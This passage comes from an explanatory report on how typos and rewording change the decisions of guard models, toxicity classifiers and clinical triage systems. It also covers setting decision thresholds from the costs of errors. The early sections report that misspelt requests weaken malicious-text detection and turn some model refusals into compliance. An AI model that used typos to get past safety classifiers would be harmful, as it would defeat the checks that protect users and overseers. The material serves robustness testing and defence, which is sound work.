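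That repair looks less complete on unfamiliar data. David and colleagues also trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign texts, the basic probe caught an average of only 38.9% of clean malicious texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The added text raised this to 47.2%. Typing errors lowered detection by 3.5 percentage points without the added text and 4.5 with it, so the added text didn't reduce the effect of typos, although the probe still caught more malicious texts with it. Moving to an unfamiliar dataset also lowered detection far more than typing errors had on familiar data.

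### When the AI system's answer changes

Typos can also change whether the language model behind a guard refuses a harmful request. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) gave several openly available language models harmful requests with typos, paraphrases and other realistic changes. The changes made the models' behaviour less stable, turning some safe refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into safe refusals.

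Such a change is often called a safety flip, but it is a change in a model's answer rather than in a classifier's decision. The answer has no score or decision threshold, and someone has to judge whether it is a refusal. A model's safety flip rate therefore can't substitute for its guard's flip rate.

David and colleagues compared three models' answers to clean and misspelt versions of the same requests and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge them. In 27 of the 294 pairs with malicious requests (9.2%), the answer changed between refusal and compliance. Twelve changed to refusal and 15 to compliance, the latter mostly when every second word had a typo. This near-even split is weak evidence about whether typos make compliance more or less likely, because the 294 pairs came from only 49 requests, each used with three models and two sets of errors.

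The judge rated the models as having understood the misspelt request in the same way as the clean one in 94.6% of the 594 pairs, which included benign requests. The answers were equivalent in only 76.6% of pairs, so a model can understand a misspelt request and still answer it differently. A company that tests a guard and a model together should record the guard's decision and the model's answer for each pair, since the same typo may affect both.

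### Older tests of toxicity classifiers

Researchers tested toxicity classifiers with misspelt text before guard models became common. HateCheck, a 2021 set of tests for hate-speech detectors, included misspelt hateful sentences. NoisyHate later used respellings that people had written online. Ye and colleagues used it to test BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API, a commercial service from Google and Jigsaw.

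At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa caught the most unaltered toxic comments (91.5%) and Perspective API the fewest (81.4%). With one word respelled in each comment, Perspective API caught 67.2% and BERT 55.7%. RoBERTa caught fewer than BERT, so its rate fell by more than 35 percentage points.

Perspective API's lead may partly reflect how Ye and colleagues chose the word to respell. They picked the word that most affected a BERT model's score, so the misspellings probably exploited weaknesses of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa more often than those of an unrelated service. Every comment in the set was toxic, so the test could not reveal false alarms. Later tests by Bassani and Sanchez and by Oblakov and colleagues could, because they included harmless requests.

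BERT and RoBERTa date from 2019 or earlier, and Perspective API changed while researchers were studying it. In a 2017 test, doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues tried the same misspelt comment in 2022, it scored 0.88. The service had become better at handling published examples, but it still missed about a third of the comments in NoisyHate. Developers may have trained their classifier on any typo set that has been public for some time, so testers should also generate new typos.

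A spelling corrector might solve part of the problem, as Bassani and Sanchez suggest, but the results in NoisyHate indicate that a guard behind one would still receive many misspelt words. Ye and colleagues tried four correctors on the respelt words. The best, based on Google's search suggestions, restored 75.5% of them, and the worst restored 58.3%. These figures overstate the correctors' success, because the scoring ignored capital letters and so counted most words with odd capitals as restored. For words with missing letters, which look most like accidental typos, the success rate ranged from 48% to 75%.

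## Test results for clinical text

Researchers have tested typos less directly on clinical text than on guard models. Of the five studies below, only *The Medium is the Message* counts decisions flipped by typos. Two others measure how typos affect average performance, and the remaining two vary tone and gender instead of spelling. None tested a model released in 2026. The language models include GPT-4, GPT-4o and several openly available ones from 2025 or earlier, so the results show which failures are possible, but not how often they occur in current models.

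### Changed treatment advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The models answered questions about 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors give advice. The researchers altered each text in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, capitals, more dramatic wording and a swapped gender. They used Llama 3 8B to label whether each answer recommended managing at home, whether it recommended seeing a clinician, and whether it recommended a test, referral or other medical resource.

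The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers could vary even on the same text. As a control, the researchers sampled extra answers to the unaltered texts and compared the flip rates. The table gives the difference from that control in percentage points, averaged over the four models. "Less care" means that the model switched to telling a patient to manage at home, or stopped advising a visit.

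| Change to the text | Home care: all flips | Home care: flips to less care | Visit: all flips | Visit: flips to less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Typos clearly made the advice less stable, and they also raised the flip rate for tests and referrals by 0.9 points. It is less clear whether they shifted the advice toward more or less care. If both rates are shares of all cases, as their definitions suggest, about 6 of the 7 extra points for home care were flips toward more care, in which the model stopped telling the patient to manage at home. Only the advice about visits shifted significantly toward less care.

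Extra spaces raised the overall flip rate for visits by less than a point, but they raised flips toward less care by 4 points. Flips toward more care must therefore have fallen about 3 points below the control. Extra spaces made the models less likely to send patients to a clinician, and a tester who looked only at the overall flip rate would miss this.

Gourabathina and colleagues used clinicians' answers to identify which reductions in care were wrong. They had these answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. Typos raised the rate of wrong reductions by 1.8 points for home care and had no significant effect on the other two questions. This increase is larger than the 1.0-point increase for all reductions in home care, which is possible because the clinicians' answers covered only some of the cases. It also suggests that differences this small are rough estimates. Overall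 accuracy did not change, although several of the nine alterations clearly increased wrong reductions in care.

In the study, advice to manage at home rose by about 5 points on average. For typos the rise was only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstated the result, reporting that the models suggested self-management 7 to 9 percent more often for all nine kinds of altered message. That range describes flips in both directions. The researchers describe their results as evidence that the models are brittle, and don't claim that a given change will reliably push advice one way.

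Averages can also hide differences in error rates between groups of patients. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients, even though the researchers had removed cases involving gender-specific conditions.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed about 1,300 cases, most of them from medical licensing exams. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the model read a written description of the case and by 6.5 points when it questioned a simulated patient. The format made almost no difference on these cases, although the researchers write that conversation amplifies the problem. Their claim is true in comparison with the treatment advice, where overall accuracy held steady. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy by 7.7 points for written descriptions, slightly more than typos did, so it is hard to attribute the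 drop from typos to spelling in particular.

### Errors in medical terms

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compared typos with homophone substitutions, such as "decease" for "disease", and deleted words. Their tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about a clinical note. They tested a GPT model and a Llama model on all three tasks, and BlueBERT, an older and smaller medical model, on the first two.

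Each kind of damage had three strengths, so there were 24 combinations of model, task and strength for each kind. The table shows how performance changed relative to clean text.

| Damage | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Typos left performance stable or better in 15 of 24 combinations and never caused a collapse. Deleting words did more harm, presumably because a reader can often recover a misspelt word but not a missing one. The study's main result, that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases, is less informative because it counts each combination three or four times, once for each performance measure.

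It is unclear how much of the text was altered. Joshi and colleagues give the three levels as 10%, 30% and 50% of characters, but they also describe choosing a percentage of words and altering 20% to 50% of the letters in each. The two methods give very different results, because errors in 10% of characters damage far more than 10% of words. They also cite earlier research in which roughly 14% of health searches contained a typo, but a search with one typo is much less garbled than most of the texts in their test.

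The evidence is weak on whether errors in medical terms hurt performance more than errors in other words. For question answering, the researchers grouped the texts by the share of damaged words that were medical terms and compared the groups' median ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. At the lowest level of damage, scores tended to fall as that share rose. The two higher levels showed no visible pattern, perhaps because so much of the text was already damaged. The researchers found no obvious trend overall and did not report a statistical test of the difference.

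They also read some of the abstracts that the models had classified. Damage to prepositions and other minor words usually changed nothing, while damage to key medical terms tended to cause errors. But for one abstract about gallbladder cancer, which the dataset labelled "digestive system disease", the model had originally chosen "neoplasm" (a tumour) and switched to the dataset's label when the perturbation damaged "carcinoma" or "cancer".

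This is a correcting flip according to the dataset's label, but a doctor might reasonably accept either category, and the model chose the labelled one only after losing the most important word in the text. In triage, losing the word "cancer" could easily turn a correct decision into a wrong one. A keyword test therefore needs someone to read the correcting flips too, because accuracy may improve when the model misses something important.

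### Details extracted from hospital reports

Some clinical systems use a language model only to extract information, not to make the decision. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recommends when a patient should return after bowel polyps are removed. Microsoft's Phi-4 language model extracts details such as each polyp's size, location and diagnosis from the colonoscopy and laboratory reports, and ordinary software then applies British guidelines to these details. In tests on 100 procedures from each of two hospital trusts, the tool made the right recommendation for 96% of procedures at one trust and 93% at the other.

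The researchers tested it with typos by making one to five changes to each report, including swapped, missing and extra letters, split words and altered capitals. They made sure that the damaged words in each altered test set included key terms such as "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia". They did not require this of every report, so many reports may have kept all their key terms intact.

They measured the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall (the share of values in the reports that the model extracts correctly):

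F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On clean reports, extraction of polyp size from the colonoscopy findings had a precision of 0.939, a recall of 0.925 and an F1 of 0.932. Typos lowered F1 modestly across the extracted fields. Size was the most sensitive, while diagnosis, specimen type and the number of specimen containers stayed stable.

These are aggregate scores for extracted details, and the main text doesn't show whether any patient's recommendation flipped. Flips can't be inferred from the scores because, under the guideline rules, the same extraction error can change one patient's recommendation and leave another's unchanged. A patient counts as high-risk with five or more premalignant polyps, or with two or more if at least one is advanced. If a typo makes the model overlook one premalignant polyp, a patient with six stays in the high-risk group and keeps the same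 recommendation, but a patient with five, none of them advanced, drops out of the group.

Size had the weakest results, which matters because the rules use it to determine whether a polyp is advanced. However, some errors may not be the model's fault. If a typo changes "12 mm" to "2 mm", a model that extracts "2 mm" has correctly read the altered report. The laboratory report might reveal the discrepancy, but the tool gives priority to the size in the colonoscopy report.

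Flipped recommendations would have been easy to count here. The model ran at temperature 0 and gave identical outputs in five repeated runs, so typos would probably have caused any flip. Flips should be counted separately for each recommendation. Only nine of the 100 patients at the first trust needed a three-year follow-up, so one new miss among them would lower overall accuracy by one percentage point but affect 11% of that group.

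Even if typos flipped a few of its decisions, the tool might still be more accurate than current practice. Zecevic and colleagues compared it with actual hospital bookings for 95 patients, using a gastroenterologist's review of the full medical record as the standard. The tool was wrong for 7 patients and the bookings were wrong for 20. Follow-up was too late or missing in 13 of the 20 booking errors and in 3 of the tool's 7 errors.

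### Withheld care and unneeded care

Comparing a model with human readers can show whether a change in the text would also have altered a clinician's decision. *The MedPerturb Dataset* contains 800 versions of clinical cases that vary in gender, style and format, but not in spelling. Its human readers were 36 medical students, who agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). On average, they recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the four language models did.

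The study concludes that gender and style changes affected the models more than the people. Part of its evidence is mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. It also depends on how much the answers vary from case to case. A model that advised home care in the same 2% of cases every time would never change its answer, but its mutual information would be only 0.14 bits. A group of people who advised home care in 40% of cases, and changed their answers in 10% of all cases, would score about 0.51 bits. The models in the study almost never advised home care, so their low mutual information doesn't prove that they changed their answers more often than the people did.

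In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten practising physicians and five language models on patient cases. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emphatic or less certain. The physicians and models answered yes or no to the same three questions about home care, visits and medical resources. The majority answer of three physicians on the original case counted as the correct decision.

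The study separates harm, which means withholding care that the patient needs (a miss), from overburden, which means advising care that the patient doesn't need (a false alarm). Most of the models caused more overburden than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. On the question of home care, Qwen2.5-32B caused less overburden than several other models but much more harm under some rewrites. DeepSeek-R1-32B often had high rates of both errors on the questions of visits and resources.

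This result is compatible with *The Medium is the Message*, even though that paper warns that altered text leads models to recommend less care. The warning rests on measures that count only flips toward less care, so a model that flips more often in both directions will do worse on them even if most of its new errors are unneeded visits. The models and instructions also differed. In the earlier study the models wrote free answers to patients, while in *Sense and Sensitivity* they acted as a decision support system giving yes-or-no answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own system will shift toward more care or toward less, and it needs to measure flips in both directions before it can weigh their costs.

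### Cases on which physicians' judgment did not change

One objection to tests like these is that the rewriting may have changed the case. A patient who says that a pain is "really" bad has arguably reported a different pain, and a model that now recommends a visit may be right. The physicians' results make this plausible, since their accuracy on medical resources was 92.1% on the original cases and 84.5% on the more emphatic ones. Only two of the four datasets had tone rewrites, however, so part of that gap comes from comparing different cases.

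Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on a smaller set of cases to answer the objection. They kept a case only if the majority of physicians gave the same answer to the original and to the rewrite. This removed any case in which the rewrite made the patient sound ill enough to change the majority decision. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could use the original to interpret the rewrite. They then recalculated accuracy on the originals for the same cases. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

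| Reader | Overall | Medical resources | Visit | Home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

One of DeepSeek's figures is probably a misprint. In every other row, the overall figure is the average of the figures for the three questions, but DeepSeek's three figures average −10.9 and its published overall figure is −14.2. The two would match if the home care figure were −10.7.

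Qwen and DeepSeek lost 13 to 14 points even on cases where the rewrite had not changed the physicians' majority decision, so most of their errors probably didn't result from a change in the correct decision.

The physicians' +0.8 is weaker evidence, because the way cases were selected almost guarantees a figure near zero. Three physicians read each version, and a case was included only if at least two of them agreed with the correct decision both before and after the rewrite. The full set is a fairer test of their consistency, and there their accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points on any question when only the patient's gender changed.

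A change in accuracy reflects the difference between harmful and correcting flips, not the total flip rate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, so harmful flips exceeded correcting flips by 3.6 per 100 decisions, but the total number of flips could be much higher. MedGemma lost little accuracy, but it was right on only 74.2% of the original cases. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 85%.

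The researchers acknowledge that two versions of a text may not be clinically equivalent even if they get the same yes-or-no answer. Physicians might advise a visit for both but want to see one of the patients much sooner. They also note that a language model wrote the changes in tone and that the test doesn't show how clinicians would use or overrule the models' advice in practice.

The same method would work for typos. Physicians who had not seen the originals would read the misspelt versions, and the tester would keep only the pairs for which the majority decision stayed the same. This would remove many typos that reverse the correct decision, such as "now" for "not" in the message about bleeding. It could still let through a typo that turns 5.0 mg of warfarin into 50 mg if the patient needed to be seen anyway, because the answer to "Should this patient come in?" would be yes both times.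 For a triage test, physicians should therefore also judge how soon the patient needs to be seen.

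## Setting the decision threshold from the costs of errors

After counting its misses and false alarms, a hospital still has to decide how much worse one is than the other. If it can quantify that difference, the result also determines the decision threshold.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a simple principle: make the decision with the lower expected cost. The cost doesn't have to be money. It can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, C_M the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm. Passing the message is a mistake only if it is urgent, so passing costs p × C_M on average. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is routine, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average. Flagging is at least as cheap as passing when

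(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_M

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, which is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, and if it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. A classifier with a threshold of 0.02 will flag many messages that are probably routine. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

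This version of the formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is not quite true in triage, because a nurse spends time on every flagged message, including the urgent ones. If that time costs 1 unit and a miss costs 50, flagging costs 1 whether or not the message is urgent, and the threshold becomes 1/50 instead of 1/51. The difference is negligible here, but at a cost ratio of 2 the threshold would be 1/2 instead of 1/3. Elkan found a similar mistake in a published table of lending costs. The table assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

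### Calibrated scores

The formula also assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that each score equals the probability that the message is urgent. For example, 20% of messages that score 0.2 should be urgent, as should 2% of those that score 0.02.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups decisions by the classifier's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a guard model is 95% confident on average in one group but right only 80% of the time, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

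*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models. The lowest average was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for AI answers, and the models tended to be overconfident. Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks and found average ECEs from 8.8% for the paper's own model to 25.8% for an early Granite Guardian, with Llama Guard 3 8B at 9.5% and Qwen3Guard 8B at 13.8%. A single model's ECE also varied widely between benchmarks, from 2.5% to 26.6% for Llama Guard 3 8B, so a published average is a poor guide to how well calibrated a model's scores will be on a particular platform's texts.

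A very low ECE doesn't guarantee that a threshold of 0.02 will work. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages score 0.005 but 3% of them are urgent, and the other 100 scores are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 2.25%, lower than the average for any guard that Lek and colleagues tested, but the classifier passes all 900 and misses 27 urgent messages. If a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1, those misses cost 1,350, while flagging all 900 would have cost 873. A hospital with a high cost ratio should therefore check calibration among the lowest scores, which takes many labelled messages because few low-scoring messages are urgent.

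Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Developers often train a classifier on a set with extra urgent messages, which makes its scores too high for ordinary mail. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when only the share of urgent messages has changed. If half the training messages were urgent but only 10% of the hospital's are, the hospital has to divide the odds that a message is urgent by 9. A score of 0.15 then means a probability of about 0.02, so to apply a probability threshold of 0.02, the hospital should set the threshold on the raw score at 0.15.

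Temperature scaling pulls overconfident scores toward 0.5 without moving them past it, so it can change many decisions at a threshold of 0.02 but none at 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos scaled ShieldGemma's scores at the strongest setting they allowed. With a cost ratio of 50, which puts the threshold at about 0.02, the scaled model would pass a text only if its original score for danger had been below about three in a billion. The scaled scores were still poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 32% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger, so a hospital or platform could not use them as probabilities.

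### The cost of the 1,000-message test

In the invented triage test of 1,000 messages, accuracy was the same with and without typos. At 50 per miss and 1 per false alarm, the errors cost:

- Clean text: 5 misses × 50 + 45 false alarms × 1 = 295
- Text with typos: 13 misses × 50 + 37 false alarms × 1 = 687

The total cost more than doubles because the 8 extra misses add 400 and the 8 avoided false alarms subtract only 8. Accuracy does not reflect this increase because it gives both kinds of error the same weight.

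Flagging every message without a classifier would cause 900 false alarms and cost 900. This is more than the classifier's total on text with typos, so the classifier is still worth using there. But flagging everything would have a lower total cost than the classifier at cost ratios above about 66 on misspelt messages, and above 171 on clean text.

### Which messages flip at a low threshold

Changing the threshold changes which messages typos can flip. The chest-tightness message, whose score fell from 0.62 to 0.41, flips at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.02. A message whose score falls from 0.025 to 0.015 flips at 0.02 but not at 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 may also raise the flip rate, since most messages are routine and many of them probably have very low scores.

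A flip does less harm on average when the message's clean score is near a cost-based threshold. If the clean score of 0.025 is a true probability, passing the message has an expected cost of 1.25 and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.975, so the flip adds only 0.275. Passing the chest-tightness message has an expected cost of 31, compared with 0.38 for flagging it, so that flip adds more than 100 times as much. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.02 could therefore reduce the harm from typos even if it produces more flips. The low threshold does not protect against very large falls in score, such as one from 0.62 to 0.01.

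### Checking the threshold on text with typos

A threshold that suits clean text may be wrong for the messages patients send. Suppose typos halve every score. A misspelt message that scores 0.01 then has a 2% chance of being urgent and should be flagged, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.02 misses it. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would fix this for misspelt messages but flag too many clean ones. If 30% of messages contain a misspelling, the best single threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.02.

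When a classifier ranks texts well but gives inaccurate probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. The hospital can take labelled messages that the developer did not use for training and keep the patients' own spelling. It can then calculate the total cost of errors at many thresholds and choose the threshold with the lowest total. If staff have corrected the spelling in the stored messages, the tester can add typos at a realistic rate.

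A threshold tuned on one kind of text can work badly on another. *DACTYL* (2025) describes a detector of AI-written text whose low threshold, tuned on one collection, produced false-alarm rates above 90% on another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated guard model's confidence scores were unstable on unfamiliar kinds of task. Neither test involved typos, but both are reasons to tune the threshold on text like what the classifier will process in use.

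No threshold works when malicious and benign texts get similar scores, as happened with the probe and some misspelt malicious texts. Other classifiers return only a decision, or scores so extreme that they amount to one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that a guard model that writes out its reasoning before deciding gave 99.8% of its scores as zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. In such cases the developer has to change the classifier itself. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* recommends giving costly errors more weight during training, because moving the threshold afterwards is not the best remedy when the model's form doesn't fit the data.

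### A cap on the miss rate

A hospital that can't agree on a cost ratio may still agree that the classifier should miss no more than 5% of urgent messages. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error within such a limit and makes the other as rare as possible.

The obvious method, setting the threshold so that the classifier misses five of 100 labelled urgent messages, leaves a 62% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, because the sample may be easier to classify than the hospital's future mail. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) showed in simulations that this method fails and proposed a stricter one, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out as a short algorithm in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*.

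Adapted to triage, the algorithm sorts the scores of n urgent messages that the developer did not use for training. If the threshold is the m-th lowest score, the classifier misses m − 1 of them, and the chance that its true miss rate exceeds the cap α is

the sum, for j from 0 to m − 1, of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j messages from n. The tester picks the largest m that keeps this chance below a chosen limit. With 100 urgent messages, a 5% cap and a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding it, m is 2. The threshold is the second-lowest score, and the classifier may miss only one of the 100 messages. With fewer than 59 urgent messages, no threshold drawn from the sample is low enough.

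This method doesn't need calibrated scores, and it doesn't depend on how common urgent messages are. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which one class becomes half as common as the other. The threshold that maximises accuracy then misclassifies 25.7% of the rarer class, while the capped threshold still misclassifies 5%. But the guarantee holds only for messages like those in the sample. If the sample had clean spelling, the miss rate on misspelt messages could be well above the cap.

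A cap also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the cap leads to a threshold of 0.01 on calibrated scores, the hospital is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It should calculate this ratio and ask whether anyone would defend it.

### Net benefit over a range of cost ratios

People who disagree about the exact cost ratio may agree on a range. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, compares classifiers over such a range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for net benefit, which for triage amounts to

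net benefit = (urgent messages caught − false alarms ÷ cost ratio) ÷ all messages

At a cost ratio of 50, the triage classifier's net benefit is 0.094 on clean text and 0.086 on text with typos, compared with 0.082 for flagging every message. A net benefit of 0.086 is equivalent to catching 86 urgent messages in every 1,000 messages with no false alarms.

The same calculation works for the three tools in the Medicaid study, using the study's counts of misses and false alarms among 2,000 messages. The table shows which option has the highest net benefit at each cost ratio.

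| Cost ratio | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 3.3 | Never flag |
| 3.3 to 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4.8 to 13 | GPT-5.5 |
| 13 to 34 | Logistic regression |
| Above 34 | Flag everything |

People who put the cost ratio anywhere between 5 and 13 can all choose GPT-5.5 without agreeing on an exact figure. At a ratio of 50, none of the three tools, as the researchers configured them, is better than flagging everything. A full decision curve would also require adjusting each classifier's threshold to match the cost ratio, which is impossible for the two language models because they returned no scores.

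*Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models used as content moderators. The model with the lowest error cost depended on the cost ratio and the share of harmful content. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most conditions, OLMo-2-7B did when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did only when harmful content was common and costly to miss. For a typo test, the tester can draw one curve for the clean text and another for the misspelt text, and see at which cost ratios typos change the best choice.

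### A middle band for people to decide

In 1970, Chow proposed a third option, which is to let the classifier decline to decide. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the classifier should decline whenever the expected cost of its best decision is higher than the cost of declining.

Suppose a quick check by staff costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer, while a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1. Passing a message has a lower expected cost than checking it if 50 × p is below 0.5, so the classifier passes messages that score below 0.01. Flagging has a lower expected cost than checking if 1 − p is below 0.5, so it flags messages that score above 0.5. It refers everything in between to a member of staff. When the patient mistypes the chest-tightness message, it now moves from flagged to referred, so a person still sees it. The message whose score falls from 0.025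 to 0.015 is referred at both scores.

Referral works only if the classifier is unsure when it is wrong. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* presents a guard that gives a score without writing out its reasoning. Referring the half of the cases on which the guard was least confident cut its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. But if a typo drops an urgent message's score from 0.62 to 0.005, the score falls below the referral band and the message is not referred. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

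The number of available reviewers often limits the width of the band. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculates the share of posts that people can review from the number of moderators, their speed and their hours. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses the two thresholds that give the best results within a fixed review budget, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. Caps on error rates can also set the band. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a paired study of posts in plain English and in a mixture of languages, allowed the classifier to pass at most 5% of hateful posts and flag at most 10% of harmless ones. It used the pair of thresholds that sent the fewest posts to people while meeting both caps.

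### Objections to putting a cost on errors

A hospital that uses a classifier can't avoid comparing a patient's delayed treatment with a nurse's lost minutes, because every threshold on calibrated scores implies a cost ratio. A threshold of 0.5 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few nurses would accept if asked directly. Many people doubt that one number can express this comparison, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that the gains and losses in most medical decisions are unknown and impossible to measure.

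This reply shows that the hospital already trades one harm against the other, but not that the trade is fair. The misses caused by typos fall on patients who misspell words, perhaps because of poor eyesight, a tremor or limited English, and a total cost doesn't show which patients are affected. The hospital can report misses separately for clean and misspelt messages and set a limit for each.

A second objection is that false alarms get worse as they accumulate. The formula gives the same weight to the first false alarm of a shift as to the three-hundredth, but by then the nurse may have stopped reading carefully. At a threshold of 0.02, only about one in 50 of the messages that score just high enough to be flagged is urgent. Flagging everything, the best option in the Medicaid table at high cost ratios, would restore the single queue that the hospital had before it bought a classifier. *Effectiveness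 of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* gives figures from a live service in which a model flagged possible suicide risk for human moderators. Judged by the moderators' decisions, the model correctly flagged 12,602 cases, missed 1,799 and raised 14,735 false alarms, which made up more than half of its flags.

The hospital can handle this by giving more weight to each false alarm as the queue grows, or by limiting the number of flags per shift and choosing the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. Both methods require a count of false alarms on misspelt text, because a classifier that flags more messages when they contain typos could use up the limit on routine ones.

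Error costs also differ from case to case. A two-day delay may be fatal for a patient with chest pain but only unpleasant for one with a skin infection. Elkan gives the example of card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. The formula still works if each case has its own costs. If missing a possible heart attack is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for such messages is about 0.005, and at a ratio of 10 it is about 0.09. But the system has to identify the type of message before choosing the threshold, and a typo in "chest" could make it choose the wrong one.

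### How one hospital project chose its threshold

*Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes a classifier that ran live in emergency departments to identify patients who might have an opioid addiction. Staff could then consider these patients for a clinical trial and for treatment with buprenorphine. The developers chose a threshold that kept false alarms low, even though the classifier would miss more patients, because few staff were available to check each alert and emergency clinicians start to ignore alerts when they get too many. The team also considered how well the scores were calibrated and how many alerts each site could expect per shift.

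The same reasoning can justify this choice, although it looks like the opposite of a threshold of 0.02. The project also had simple rules that caught patients by other signs, such as a complaint related to opioids, an overdose antidote given before arrival, or a score above 7 on a scale of opioid withdrawal symptoms. Because of these rules, a patient missed by the classifier is less likely to go unnoticed, so the cost of a miss is lower and the right threshold is higher. However, if a rule depends on a typed complaint, a typo could make both the rule and the classifier miss the patient, so a typo test should cover both.

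Another hospital programme lets the clinicians who will receive the alerts choose the threshold. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the programme's developers show the clinical team, for several thresholds, the number of alerts, the share that are right and the share of cases caught. A hospital could add the same figures for misspelt messages to show clinicians how many additional urgent messages each threshold would miss because of typos.

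## How many flips are acceptable, and how many tests show it

The cost ratio that sets the decision threshold can also set the pass mark. The hospital decides how much extra error cost it will tolerate from typos, then uses the ratio to work out how many new errors that allows.

### A pass mark from costs

Net new misses are the misses on text with typos minus the misses on clean text, and the same subtraction gives net new false alarms. With C_M as the cost of a miss and C_FA as the cost of a false alarm,

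added cost per message = (net new misses × C_M + net new false alarms × C_FA) ÷ number of messages

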